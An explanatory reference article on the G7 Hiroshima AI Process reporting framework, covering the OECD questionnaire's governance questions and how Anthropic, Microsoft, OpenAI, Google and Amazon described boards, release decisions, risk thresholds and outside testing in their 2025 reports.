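# Governance and accountability disclosures under the G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework

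## The code of conduct and the decision to monitor it, 2023 to 2024

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations that build or deploy advanced AI systems describe how they manage the risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum of 38 countries, runs it for the Group of Seven (G7) and publishes the answers. Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025 and received 25 reports, and the OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Both versions build on a code of conduct that the G7 governments released in October 2023. *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), written by lawyers at the firm Covington, points out that neither the code nor the questionnaire is based on binding law.

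The questions range from security testing to watermarks. Those on governance cover who inside a company decides about AI risk and who supervises those people. Companies publish little about this in a common form. Most AI documentation describes a single dataset or model, so a reader can learn how a model scored on a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge but not who could have stopped its release. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) that reporting on a whole institution helps here because it connects individual systems to the processes by which a company designs, releases and oversees them. They would like reports to explain who has authority to decide in high-risk situations, how independent the safety teams are from the product teams, and what oversight the board exercises.

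When the questionnaire opened, the OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete it, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This makes the questionnaire one of the few places where rival AI companies answer the same questions about who is responsible for risk. But their answers are comparable only if they describe the same thing in enough detail to set side by side, and verifiable only if someone outside the company can find out whether they are true.

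### The Hiroshima summit and the eleven actions

The G7 is an informal group of seven governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. The G7 presidency passes to a different member each year, so Japan led the Process at first and Italy took over in 2024.

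The code of conduct followed on 30 October 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) dates its endorsement by the G7's digital and technology ministers to 1 December, as part of the Comprehensive Policy Framework. The framework also contains guiding principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers voluntary guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 presents the code as provisional, for companies to follow while governments work out "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

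The code of conduct lists eleven actions. Companies should test for risks and reduce them throughout development (action 1), watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release (action 2), publish what their systems can and cannot do (action 3), and share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers (action 4). Action 5 concerns governance. The other six cover security, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

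In action 5, the G7 calls on organisations to "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". A company should write risk management policies, update them regularly and apply them across a system's life. It should also create organisational mechanisms to carry out the policies, including "accountability and governance processes to evaluate and mitigate risks", and train staff so that they know their duties. The G7 expects it to disclose both the policies and the mechanisms. Disclosure matters most for the later questionnaire, which would have nothing to collect if companies did the rest in private.

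Action 5 also leaves companies a lot of discretion. The G7 did not mention boards, committees or named officers in the code. It set no format or interval for disclosure, and it qualified several duties with "where appropriate" or "where feasible". A company whose directors can block a release and a company with a two-page policy on its website could both claim to follow action 5.

The terms missing from the code come from ordinary corporate governance. A board of directors supervises a company's management and can normally dismiss the chief executive. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject, such as audit or safety, and reports to the full board. An accountable officer is a named person or post, usually within management, that answers for decisions about AI risk. The difference between board and management bodies is easy to miss in company documents. For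 example, a "safety committee" of executives who all report to the chief executive is a management body, and its existence is not evidence of board oversight.

Under action 1 of the code, developers should also use independent external testing alongside their own and keep the decisions they make during development traceable. For companies' own organisation, the G7 only encouraged "internal AI governance structures and policies, including self-assessment mechanisms" in the preamble. The code therefore provides for outsiders to test AI systems, but not for them to examine how a company makes its risk decisions.

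### From Trento to a questionnaire

The G7 had already promised in the code's preamble to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", in consultation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative on AI policy.

Italy took over the presidency in 2024, and the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. In an annex to the Trento Declaration, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they followed up the promise by committing to identify, develop and introduce tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code. The stated aims are to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI and to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". The monitoring covers only organisations that commit to the code "on a voluntary basis".

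That restriction makes the second aim very hard to meet. A regulator enforcing a law can inspect everyone the law covers, but the G7 had no inspectors or penalties here and could only collect information from volunteers. Public self-reports can help somewhat with accountability, because people can later question a company about its public claims. They are a poor way to measure the code's effectiveness. Companies that ignore the code never enter the data, so the volunteers can't be compared with them, and a company's description of its own practices can't show whether the code caused them or they existed already.

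The ministers at Trento did not settle how to monitor the code, and the G7's Digital and Tech Working Group asked the OECD to find a method. The OECD was a natural choice because the G7 had built the code on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. By the leaders' summit in Apulia in June 2024, the plan had become a reporting framework, and the leaders reaffirmed their commitment to it in their communiqué.

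According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a task force of 17 organisations informed the framework's development. Fourteen were companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately as the OECD does. They included most of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three were the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a non-profit. Future respondents therefore had a large say in the questions they would answer. This probably made the questionnaire more practical to complete, but it may also have kept out questions that companies did not want. Taking part did not commit anyone to report, and neither Meta nor Mistral AI is among the thirteen companies whose pledges the OECD announced at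 the launch.

### The 2024 pilot

The OECD tried out a draft of the questionnaire in the summer of 2024. The OECD's report on the findings, *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), dates the pilot from 19 July to 6 September and counts 20 responding organisations in ten countries. The joint statement from the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), held in Cernobbio in October, gives the same dates. The Italian presidency's summary, the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), gives a start date of 9 July, which looks like an error, but agrees on the number of organisations and countries. Respondents came from five G7 countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Canada) and from Switzerland, Spain, the Netherlands, Israel and Denmark.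 France and Italy, the remaining G7 members, had no participants, although French and Italian organisations sat on the task force.

The participants were AI developers, large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes, universities, and consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing. The G7 members kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid. As a result, outsiders cannot compare a company's 2024 answers with what it published in 2025.

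Participants liked the draft's broad coverage, its close fit with the code, and its potential to become an international mechanism for reporting on AI. They complained mostly about the work of filling it in. The table compares the requests the OECD counted with what version 1 contained.

| What participants asked for | Organisations | What version 1 contained |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 of 20 | 39 questions in seven sections |
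| More flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks | 13 | An online form, with a Word copy for internal drafting |
| Clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | Notes on the types of question; no page limit |
| Explanations of key terms | 9 | A broad definition of "advanced AI systems"; no common definition of "unreasonable risks" |
| Better alignment with other voluntary schemes | 6 | By the OECD's account, alignment with several risk management systems |
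| Clarity on how the OECD would use and share answers | 6 | Publication of every report in full |

Some of these changes came from a plan that the Italian presidency published in October 2024. The presidency promised to streamline the text, build an adaptable online form, create a brand for participating organisations, and map existing AI reporting schemes to avoid duplication. Requests for convenience were more successful than requests that would have made the answers more uniform. Version 1 had no page limit, and Bogen and colleagues were still recommending worked examples of good reporting in January 2026.

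The nine organisations that wanted key terms explained had singled out "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents" as ambiguous. The first question in the final text, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is how each organisation defines or classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". This leaves participants to define a term that some of them had wanted explained. A company's own definition of unacceptable risk is worth knowing, but two companies can both report that they prevent unreasonable risks and mean quite different things, so the reader has to work out each definition before comparing anything else.

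Disclosure was also contested. Pilot participants had asked for a choice of levels, such as full disclosure or publication of aggregate results only, and four organisations raised concerns about making confidential or commercially sensitive information public. The OECD chose full publication and advised organisations to leave sensitive material out. Aggregate results would not have shown what a particular company's board does, so comparing companies required full publication. However, companies decide what counts as sensitive, and that could easily include details of internal decision-making.

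None of the six requests the OECD counted was for an outside check on the answers. This is not very surprising, since most participants were trying out a form they might later have to sign.

### Who may report

The OECD set two conditions for taking part, one about the kind of AI and one about the country. The first excludes almost nobody. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer, from the inputs they receive, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition sets no threshold for capability, cost or computing power, so a spam filter or a credit-scoring model would seem to qualify. Organisations that only deploy such systems may report as well as those that develop them. The G7 had written the code for developers of "the most advanced" systems, so the questionnaire is open to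 many organisations outside the code's original audience. Telecoms operators, consultancies and frontier developers can all file on the same form, and anyone interested in frontier developers has to pick out a handful of reports.

The second condition is that the organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that is an OECD member, is a member of GPAI, or adheres to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the legal instrument that contains the AI Principles. Membership in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a group of governments that support the Process, does not by itself make a country's companies eligible. The group had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026.

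An eligible organisation must answer every question, renew its report at least every twelve months, and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD Secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire are listed by name and logo on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD says this is neither an endorsement of their practices nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

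## The questionnaire of February 2025 and what it asks about governance

The OECD launched version 1 of the questionnaire on 7 February 2025 as part of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) had pledged to complete it. All thirteen did, according to the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled.

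The deadline for first reports was 15 April 2025, and after that organisations could file at any time. The OECD was less consistent about renewal. In its press release, it said organisations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, while the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) mentions "annual reporting expectations". The filing rules are the strictest of the three. The OECD may remove a participant from the HAIP Brand page if it has not reported for over a year, and it may ask for extra submissions in between. The main penalty for not filing a second report is losing a logo on a web page, although readers need that report to see how a company's governance has changed.

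### Seven parts and 39 questions

| Part | Subject | Questions | Code actions the OECD lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2 | Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3 | Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4 | Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
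| 5 | Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6 | Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7 | Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The OECD asks for more information than the total of 39 questions suggests, because many of them combine several questions. The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had 53 numbered questions in the order of the code's eleven actions. The OECD reduced the number to 39 mostly by merging questions. Question 1e, for example, requires a company to cover its risk metrics and their caveats, the channels through which people can report vulnerabilities, and any rewards for those who do, all in one text box. If a company covers one of these and forgets the other two, there is no empty box to show the omission.

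The OECD also dropped most of the yes/no boxes and lists of options that the draft had mixed with open questions. In the text of version 1, it marks only one question as yes or no (1d, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks), and nearly all the others take free-text answers.

The questionnaire sets no page limit, and the 24 reports in the table run from 9 to 60 pages. Among the frontier developers, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Ten pages for 39 questions is about a quarter of a page each, which is enough to name the person responsible for AI risk but leaves little room to explain how a decision gets made.

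In the pilot, companies had to complete the online form in a single session, whereas the site for version 1, the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, lets them save a draft and return to it. This small change is probably useful because answers on security, privacy and governance tend to come from different departments.

At the launch, the OECD announced that companies could for the first time provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risk. Rival companies do answer the same questions, but most of the governance questions are loosely worded, so the answers may not describe the same thing.

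### The eight questions of part 4

The OECD lists code actions for each part of the questionnaire rather than for individual questions, but a question's wording and its place in the pilot draft usually make clear which action it relates to.

Question 4a is the most important one for governance. Its first part is "How has AI risk management been embedded in your organization's governance framework?" and its second is about when, and in what circumstances, the organisation updates its policies. Both parts relate to action 5, on governance and risk management policies. The equivalent question in the draft was which policies the organisation had developed. The new wording is better suited to governance because a list of policies doesn't show who applies them.

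The OECD doesn't define "governance framework", so one company may take it to mean the board, its committees and the executives under them, while another may take it to mean internal AI policies. Both answers would be correct, but a reader couldn't compare them. The question also assumes that the company has already embedded AI risk management in its governance framework, so a company that hasn't done this has no obvious place to say so.

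A full answer to question 4a would name the body that reviews AI risk and its chair, and specify which decisions that body makes and which it escalates. It would also give the date of and reason for the last policy revision. A company could instead write that it has integrated AI risk into its enterprise risk management (its system for tracking all kinds of risk) and reviews its policies regularly. That answer would be uninformative because almost any large company could truthfully give it.

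The OECD asks in question 4b whether relevant staff receive training on governance policies and risk management practices, and how. This also comes from action 5. The useful details are which staff are trained, how often, whether the training is compulsory and how many people have completed it. An answer such as "All employees learn about responsible AI" would satisfy the form, but the training could be a single twenty-minute video.

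Question 4c covers whether and how the company communicates its risk management policies to users or the public, which is the disclosure half of action 5. The answer is one of the easier ones to check, since a policy is either public or not. A good answer would link to dated versions of each public policy and list those that remain internal, while a weak one would link to a general page about the company's principles.

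Question 4d moves to incidents and to action 2. The OECD asks whether the company documents the steps it takes after a reported incident and keeps those records. Without them, an internal investigator cannot reconstruct who decided what. A company could explain who opens a record, who can close it and who reviews the closed ones. If it replied that it logs incidents in its incident management system, readers would learn almost nothing beyond what is in the question.

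Questions 4e and 4f, which both serve action 4 on information sharing, overlap heavily. In 4e the company describes how it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others. In 4f it describes how it shares information about incidents with relevant stakeholders "as appropriate", and whether it reports on incidents publicly. An informative reply to either would specify which government bodies or competitors the company notifies, how serious an incident must be before it does so, and how quickly it sends the notice, ideally with an example. The phrase "as appropriate" makes it easy to give an empty answer, because a company can repeat that it shares information with relevant stakeholders as appropriate.

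Question 4g, on how the company shares research and best practices on managing risk, has the least to do with governance. In the draft it belonged to action 8, on safety research, which the OECD doesn't list for part 4. A company with a long publication list can answer it at length without revealing anything about how it makes decisions.

The last question, 4h, is whether the organisation uses international technical standards or best practices for its AI risk management and governance policies. It relates to action 10. In the draft, the OECD had asked whether organisations had adopted international technical standards relating to AI and, if so, "which ones". Version 1 has no such follow-up in 4h, and "or best practices" lets a company answer yes without using any standard. An answer such as "We align with leading international standards" omits the useful details, which are the standard's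 name, the parts of the business it covers, and whether an outside body has certified the company or the company only claims to follow it.

Four of the eight questions in part 4 (4c, 4e, 4f and 4g) are about what the company tells other people, and only 4a is about how it organises decisions on risk. The OECD also lists action 11, on personal data and intellectual property, for part 4, although none of the eight questions deals with either. Under action 11, the draft included a question on how organisations comply with the laws of different jurisdictions. It would have fitted well in part 4, but the OECD left it out of version 1.

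### Questions elsewhere that bear on accountability

Two questions in the first two parts nearly address the decision to release a model. In 1c the OECD asks how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage", and in 2b it asks how testing informs the actions the organisation takes on risks. A company could use its answers to explain who reads the test results and what result would delay a launch, but a plain description of the tests is a complete answer to 1c. The draft also included a question about the checkpoints at which organisations run evaluations, but version 1 has no question about them. The draft question was in line with action 1 of the code, where the G7 calls for testing at several points, especially before deployment.

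In question 1f, the company explains whether it uses independent external expertise to identify and assess risks, and whether third parties can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to it. The part on third-party reports overlaps with 1e, which covers whether reporting channels are open to "a diverse set of stakeholders" and whether the company rewards responsible disclosure. A detailed answer on outside experts would name the organisations, describe their access, and state whether they worked before or after release and whether they were free to publish. Even that answer would mostly concern the testing of AI systems. Neither 1f nor the code calls for external assurance of a company's governance.

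Question 2g covers information security. The last of its five sub-questions is whether the organisation has an insider threat detection programme, and a bare "yes" would answer it. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who might steal or leak valuable material, such as a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). Employees can also be the first to notice that managers are ignoring a risk, but version 1 has no question about how the company protects staff who raise such concerns. The "diverse set of stakeholders" in question 1e could include employees, but the question doesn't prompt companies to discuss them.

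In question 3a, companies describe their public documentation on what their systems can and can't do, how often they update it, how it covers major new releases, and which of several kinds of information it includes. These include the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In the pilot draft this was a list of boxes to tick, with room for comments, so a reader could have quickly counted how many companies claim to publish their red-teaming results. In version 1 the same list is part of the question and companies reply in prose, so the reader has to work out which items each reply covers.

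Question 3b is about how the company shares the outcomes of its risk evaluations with governments, researchers, civil society and other organisations. The OECD doesn't ask when the company shares them, which matters a lot for accountability. A government body may be able to object to a release if it receives the results beforehand, but afterwards it can only comment. Still, the answers to 3a and 3b are valuable because they point to documents that outsiders can read, which is rarely true of the answers in part 4.

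### What version 1 does not ask

No question in version 1 names the board of directors, an officer responsible for AI risk, internal audit or the power to stop a release. (Internal audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, and normally reports to the board so that the managers it checks don't control it.) The closest wording is "embedded" in question 4a. A company therefore discloses board oversight only if it chooses to. In the first 19 reports, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* found board-level oversight only "in some instances". This could mean that few boards supervise AI risk or that few companies thought to mention it, and the questionnaire doesn't show which.

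The OECD's longer draft of the questionnaire did not mention a board or an officer in its questions on action 5 either. Those questions covered policies, updates, public communication, privacy and training. The omission goes back to the code itself, in which the G7 left such mechanisms to each organisation.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out questions about boards, but I don't find it very convincing as a reason to omit the subject entirely. The board's role is one of the most important facts about a frontier developer's governance. Of the 24 organisations in the table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, three had fewer than ten employees and one was a preparatory school in South Korea. A question about board committees would make little sense to a consultancy of four people, and more questions might have put off small organisations. However, several organisations marked questions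 "not applicable", and a tiny firm could have done the same with one on boards.

### The governance checklist

Because the form doesn't request most of these facts, a reader who wants to compare companies needs a fixed list of items to look for. The seven items below are a reading aid created for this reference. The OECD and the G7 do not use them, and a company that omits some breaks no rule of the framework.

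| Fact to look for | What counts as disclosure | Does version 1 ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable officer | A named person or post that answers for AI risk decisions | No |
| Body that decides on release | The person or committee that approves a new system | No; 1c covers only the testing |
| Board or committee role | Which directors supervise AI risk, and what information reaches them | No |
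| Power to halt, and escalation | Who can stop or delay a release, and how a concern gets to them | No |
| Independence of safety reviewers | Whether reviewers answer to someone other than the managers of the product | No |
| Internal audit or external assurance | Who checked the company's claims about itself, when, and with what result | In part; 1f covers outside experts and 4h covers standards |
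| Revision of policies | The schedule or events that lead to a revision | Yes, in 4a |

Most of the items overlap with what Bogen and colleagues want reports to explain. Besides decision-making authority, safety teams and boards, they want reports to cover escalation paths and the roles responsible at each stage of a system's life. They also want reports to disclose which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what they found. The last item on the checklist comes from 4a.

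The authority to approve a release and the authority to halt one are separate items because different people can hold them. A committee may approve every launch while the chief executive can overrule it, or a safety lead may be able to delay a launch without having a vote on it. A company that describes only its approval committee leaves out what happens when someone disagrees with the committee.

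NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, has appointed Co-Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers, a post that would satisfy the first item. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) describes managing AI risk as one of their key responsibilities. Naming such a post takes one sentence, gives outsiders someone to question, and lets them compare the answer with another company's, whereas "senior leadership is accountable for responsible AI" does not identify anybody.

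A blank on the checklist means that the company has not disclosed an arrangement, not that the arrangement doesn't exist. Companies are answering the questions on the form, and the OECD advises them to leave out sensitive material. A blank is slightly more informative where the form does ask, as it does about the revision of policies. Blanks may also be more common where arrangements are weak, since a company with a strong safety committee has more reason to volunteer a description than one whose committee can only advise.

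Some companies answer by linking to a policy on their own website, which may well contain the requested information. But the company can edit or delete that page without filing a new report, so information in the report itself is better evidence of what the company was prepared to state when it filed.

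## What frontier developers said about governance in their 2025 reports

Five frontier developers filed reports in 2025. The OECD dates the submissions of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to 15 April, the deadline for first reports, and Google's to 18 April. Amazon, which had pledged in February to take part, filed on 31 October. Bogen and colleagues put its report at 23 pages.

The first 19 reports came out in April. Some of their answers on governance are detailed and others are not, although the OECD's accompanying announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, credits the participants with "detailed information on their practices". The companies also put similar facts under different questions, so a reader who compares the reports question by question will miss some of these similarities.

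### Answers in the report and answers by link

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers only refer the reader elsewhere, usually to a named section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. One answer is just "yes", and the other five contain some information of their own. Part 4, on governance, has eight questions. Anthropic answers one of them (4b, on staff training) entirely in the report, answers two with a short statement and a reference, and gives only references for the other five.

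Anthropic begins its reply to 4a, the main governance question, with its legal form as a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It writes that this status "aligns our corporate governance with our mission". For the rest, it refers readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI. The legal form affects what directors are supposed to consider, but it doesn't show how strong the board's oversight is or who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

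Answering with links lets a company keep its policies in one place and avoid publishing two versions that disagree, and participants in the 2024 pilot had asked for links. The drawback is that linked pages change. Version 2.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 31 March 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic filed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six later versions, from 14 May 2025 to 8 July 2026. Because the versions are dated, a careful reader can work out which one applied at the time of filing, but someone who just follows the link may mistake a newer policy for the one Anthropic was describing.

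Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also relies on links, though less heavily. In the first two parts, 10 of its 16 answers refer to the Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. These answers usually include a one-paragraph summary and the title of the relevant section.

Amazon's report also "focuses on the Amazon Nova models", the company's family of AI models, although Amazon builds and uses AI in many of its businesses. This narrow scope makes the technical answers more precise but is less suitable for questions about governance, because an account of one product line can leave out the bodies that oversee the whole company.

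Microsoft, OpenAI and Google mostly answered in their own words. Some of the material in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) seems to come from another publication. For example, Microsoft measures the growth of its responsible AI staff since "the 2024 transparency report", meaning its annual Responsible AI Transparency Report. One introductory paragraph also appears twice. The report's length of 60 pages is therefore a poor measure of how much Microsoft disclosed about governance, although it disclosed more than Anthropic or OpenAI on several points.

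### Officers and boards

Microsoft names three people, while Anthropic and OpenAI name none in their governance answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is at the top of its governance structure, along with a Responsible AI Council led by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The council meets quarterly to review the company's progress on its commitments.

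Below them, corporate vice-presidents, whom Microsoft calls "accountable executives", are responsible for AI policy in their own groups and also sit on the council. Each has a Division Lead who runs the procedures and keeps the vice-president informed. A central Office of Responsible AI defines the roles and manages the reviews of sensitive products. Microsoft describes this hierarchy fairly completely, although it doesn't identify the individual vice-presidents. An outsider could write to Smith or Scott about a decision.

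The council is a management body. Microsoft says it also regularly reports its progress to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy committee and asks for its guidance. Judging by its name, the committee probably covers AI as one subject among several. Microsoft doesn't explain how often the committee discusses AI, what information it receives or whether it can overrule the executives.

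All of this appears in Microsoft's answer to question 4b, which is about staff training. Its answer to 4a is a history of its principles and policies that mentions neither the council nor the board, apparently because Microsoft took the undefined term "governance framework" to mean its set of policies. A reader who compared only the companies' answers to 4a would find a board committee at OpenAI and could wrongly conclude that Microsoft has none.

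OpenAI writes in section 4a of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that the board's Safety and Security Committee "has oversight of the Company's risk management decisions". According to its answer on information security (2g), the same committee oversees its programme for cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats. OpenAI also mentions reporting to executives and the board on security risks.

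As worded, OpenAI's answer gives its committee a stronger role than Microsoft's does. OpenAI's committee deals specifically with safety and security and oversees decisions, whereas Microsoft's receives reports and gives guidance. But "oversight" could mean that the directors approve each major decision or that they read a summary afterwards, and OpenAI doesn't list the committee's members or explain what it can do when it disagrees with management. The two answers can be compared on whether a committee exists and what it is called, but not on how much power it has.

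Anthropic does not mention its board or name any officer or committee in the report, so readers looking for these details have to start with the links.

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's answer to question 4a comes closest of all the governance answers to describing how a company approves a new model. Before a frontier model or other significant launch, an "internal cross-functional group of senior company leaders" reviews the safety evaluations and the measures taken to reduce risk, then makes recommendations to management. In "certain circumstances", a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft also reviews the launch.

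OpenAI's answer is useful because it separates advice from decisions. The senior leaders make recommendations, and someone in management presumably decides, although OpenAI doesn't say who. It also doesn't name the group or its members, or say whether management has ever rejected its advice. OpenAI says the joint board reviews in "certain circumstances," which could mean every major model or only an occasional product.

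Microsoft, the other party to the joint board, doesn't mention it in its own answers on governance and oversight (4a and 4b). Someone interested in how Microsoft oversees advanced AI would therefore learn about the board only from OpenAI's report. The omission doesn't show that either company is wrong, because the questionnaire has no question about bodies shared between companies.

Microsoft devotes far more space to a different procedure, its Sensitive Uses review. Employees have to submit a system for review if its use or misuse could:

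- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine human rights.

In 2024, employees submitted 396 cases for review, 77% of which involved generative AI. The review ends with requirements for the product team that often go beyond Microsoft's general rules. For Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of findings in a radiology report, these requirements led the team to switch the feature off by default and make a radiologist sign off on every draft before it enters a patient's record. The team also had to write documentation for customers and give radiologists a way to send feedback.

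If Microsoft's account is accurate, the example is good evidence that reviewers can impose conditions, but weaker evidence about authority to approve or refuse. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 396 cases it rejected or delayed, who settles disagreements between reviewers and product teams, or which person or committee gives final approval to a frontier model. For lower-risk models and products, the developing team usually does the red-teaming, and Microsoft reviews the work as part of a "launch readiness assessment".

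In its answers on risk and testing in the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google writes that the results of testing before launch help to "inform launch decisions", but it does not identify who makes those decisions. It does describe the stages of a release: testing inside the company, then by trusted outside testers, then among a small share of users.

### Thresholds and the power to stop

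Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft and Amazon use nearly the same three areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to carry out AI research (which Microsoft places within a wider category of advanced autonomy). This overlap originates in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft made with fifteen other organisations in May 2024. Microsoft traces its Frontier Governance Framework to the commitments, and Amazon cites its endorsement of them in its own framework.

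The rules that follow from the thresholds are fairly easy to compare:

- OpenAI requires enough safeguards before it deploys a model with a "High" capability score, and before it develops a model with a "Critical" score any further.
- Microsoft may deploy models with low or medium risk with appropriate safeguards. Models with high or critical risk go through further review and need mitigations before deployment.
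- Amazon puts safeguards in place before it deploys any model that reaches one of its thresholds.
- Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that it sets below the dangerous level, so that it has time to prepare a response.

Google's categories also include deceptive alignment, roughly the danger that a model hides its real aims from its developers.

A threshold constrains a company only if someone has the job of deciding when a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. People within a company can disagree about both, especially when a launch date is close. The companies' answers about thresholds are vague about who decides. Microsoft makes an unusually direct commitment that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment", but it doesn't specify whether the decision to pause belongs to Nadella, the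 council or the head of a product group.

The reports also give little detail on how employees can raise concerns. In its answer to 1e, on reporting channels, Microsoft says staff have several, including an anonymous one, but doesn't explain who reads the anonymous reports or how it protects the people who make them. OpenAI's answer is about outsiders and covers a disclosure policy, a form for reporting unexpected model behaviour and a bug bounty (payments to people who find security flaws). OpenAI also lists "unclear escalation paths" among the risks it watches for in AI systems, but it doesn't describe its own escalation path for an employee who believes a model isn't ready.

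Anthropic again answers 1e with links. Most of its answers lead to the same page, and a July 2026 copy of that page lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This is more detail than Microsoft gave, but the 2026 copy doesn't show what readers would have found in April 2025.

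### Independent reviewers and outside checks

Microsoft makes the clearest statement about the independence of safety reviewers. Its AI Red Team, set up in 2018, is separate from the product teams and tests the models and products that the company designates as high risk. Product teams generally test the rest themselves. The designation is therefore important, because products classified as lower risk may not be tested independently. Microsoft doesn't specify who makes the designation or which executive the red team reports to.

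At OpenAI, senior leaders from different functions review launches. They might be more independent than a group drawn only from the product side, but OpenAI doesn't identify the functions. Google describes two internal red teams in 1c, one for security and one for harmful content, but doesn't explain how they relate to the managers of the products they test.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 allows an unusually direct comparison of companies' disclosures about outside checks on their risk management. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Microsoft obtained certification in early 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. OpenAI wrote that the standard was "currently under review for future alignment". Google reported in 1g that it had contributed to writing the standard, which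 is different from following it or being certified.

Microsoft's certificate is the closest thing to external assurance of governance in these answers, since an independent body examined how the company manages AI risk. But it covers only two workplace products, not Microsoft's decisions about frontier models. Microsoft doesn't name the certifier in its answer.

OpenAI reports that it has its security measures independently audited at least once a year. Such an audit could uncover poor protection of model weights, but it wouldn't normally examine whether the senior leaders had good reasons for recommending a launch. OpenAI also writes that it reviews incident records as part of internal audits, but it doesn't explain whether those audits go beyond security.

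The companies disclose more about outside testing of their models:

- OpenAI names the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies, and the independent testers METR and Apollo.
- Amazon names METR for its evaluation of automated AI research and Nemesys Insights for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both in connection with its Nova Premier model.
- Google describes the work without the names. For Gemini 1.5, outside groups that included a government body designed their own tests, and some of them worked full time while others spent one or two days a week.
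- Microsoft refers to "qualified and expert external actors".

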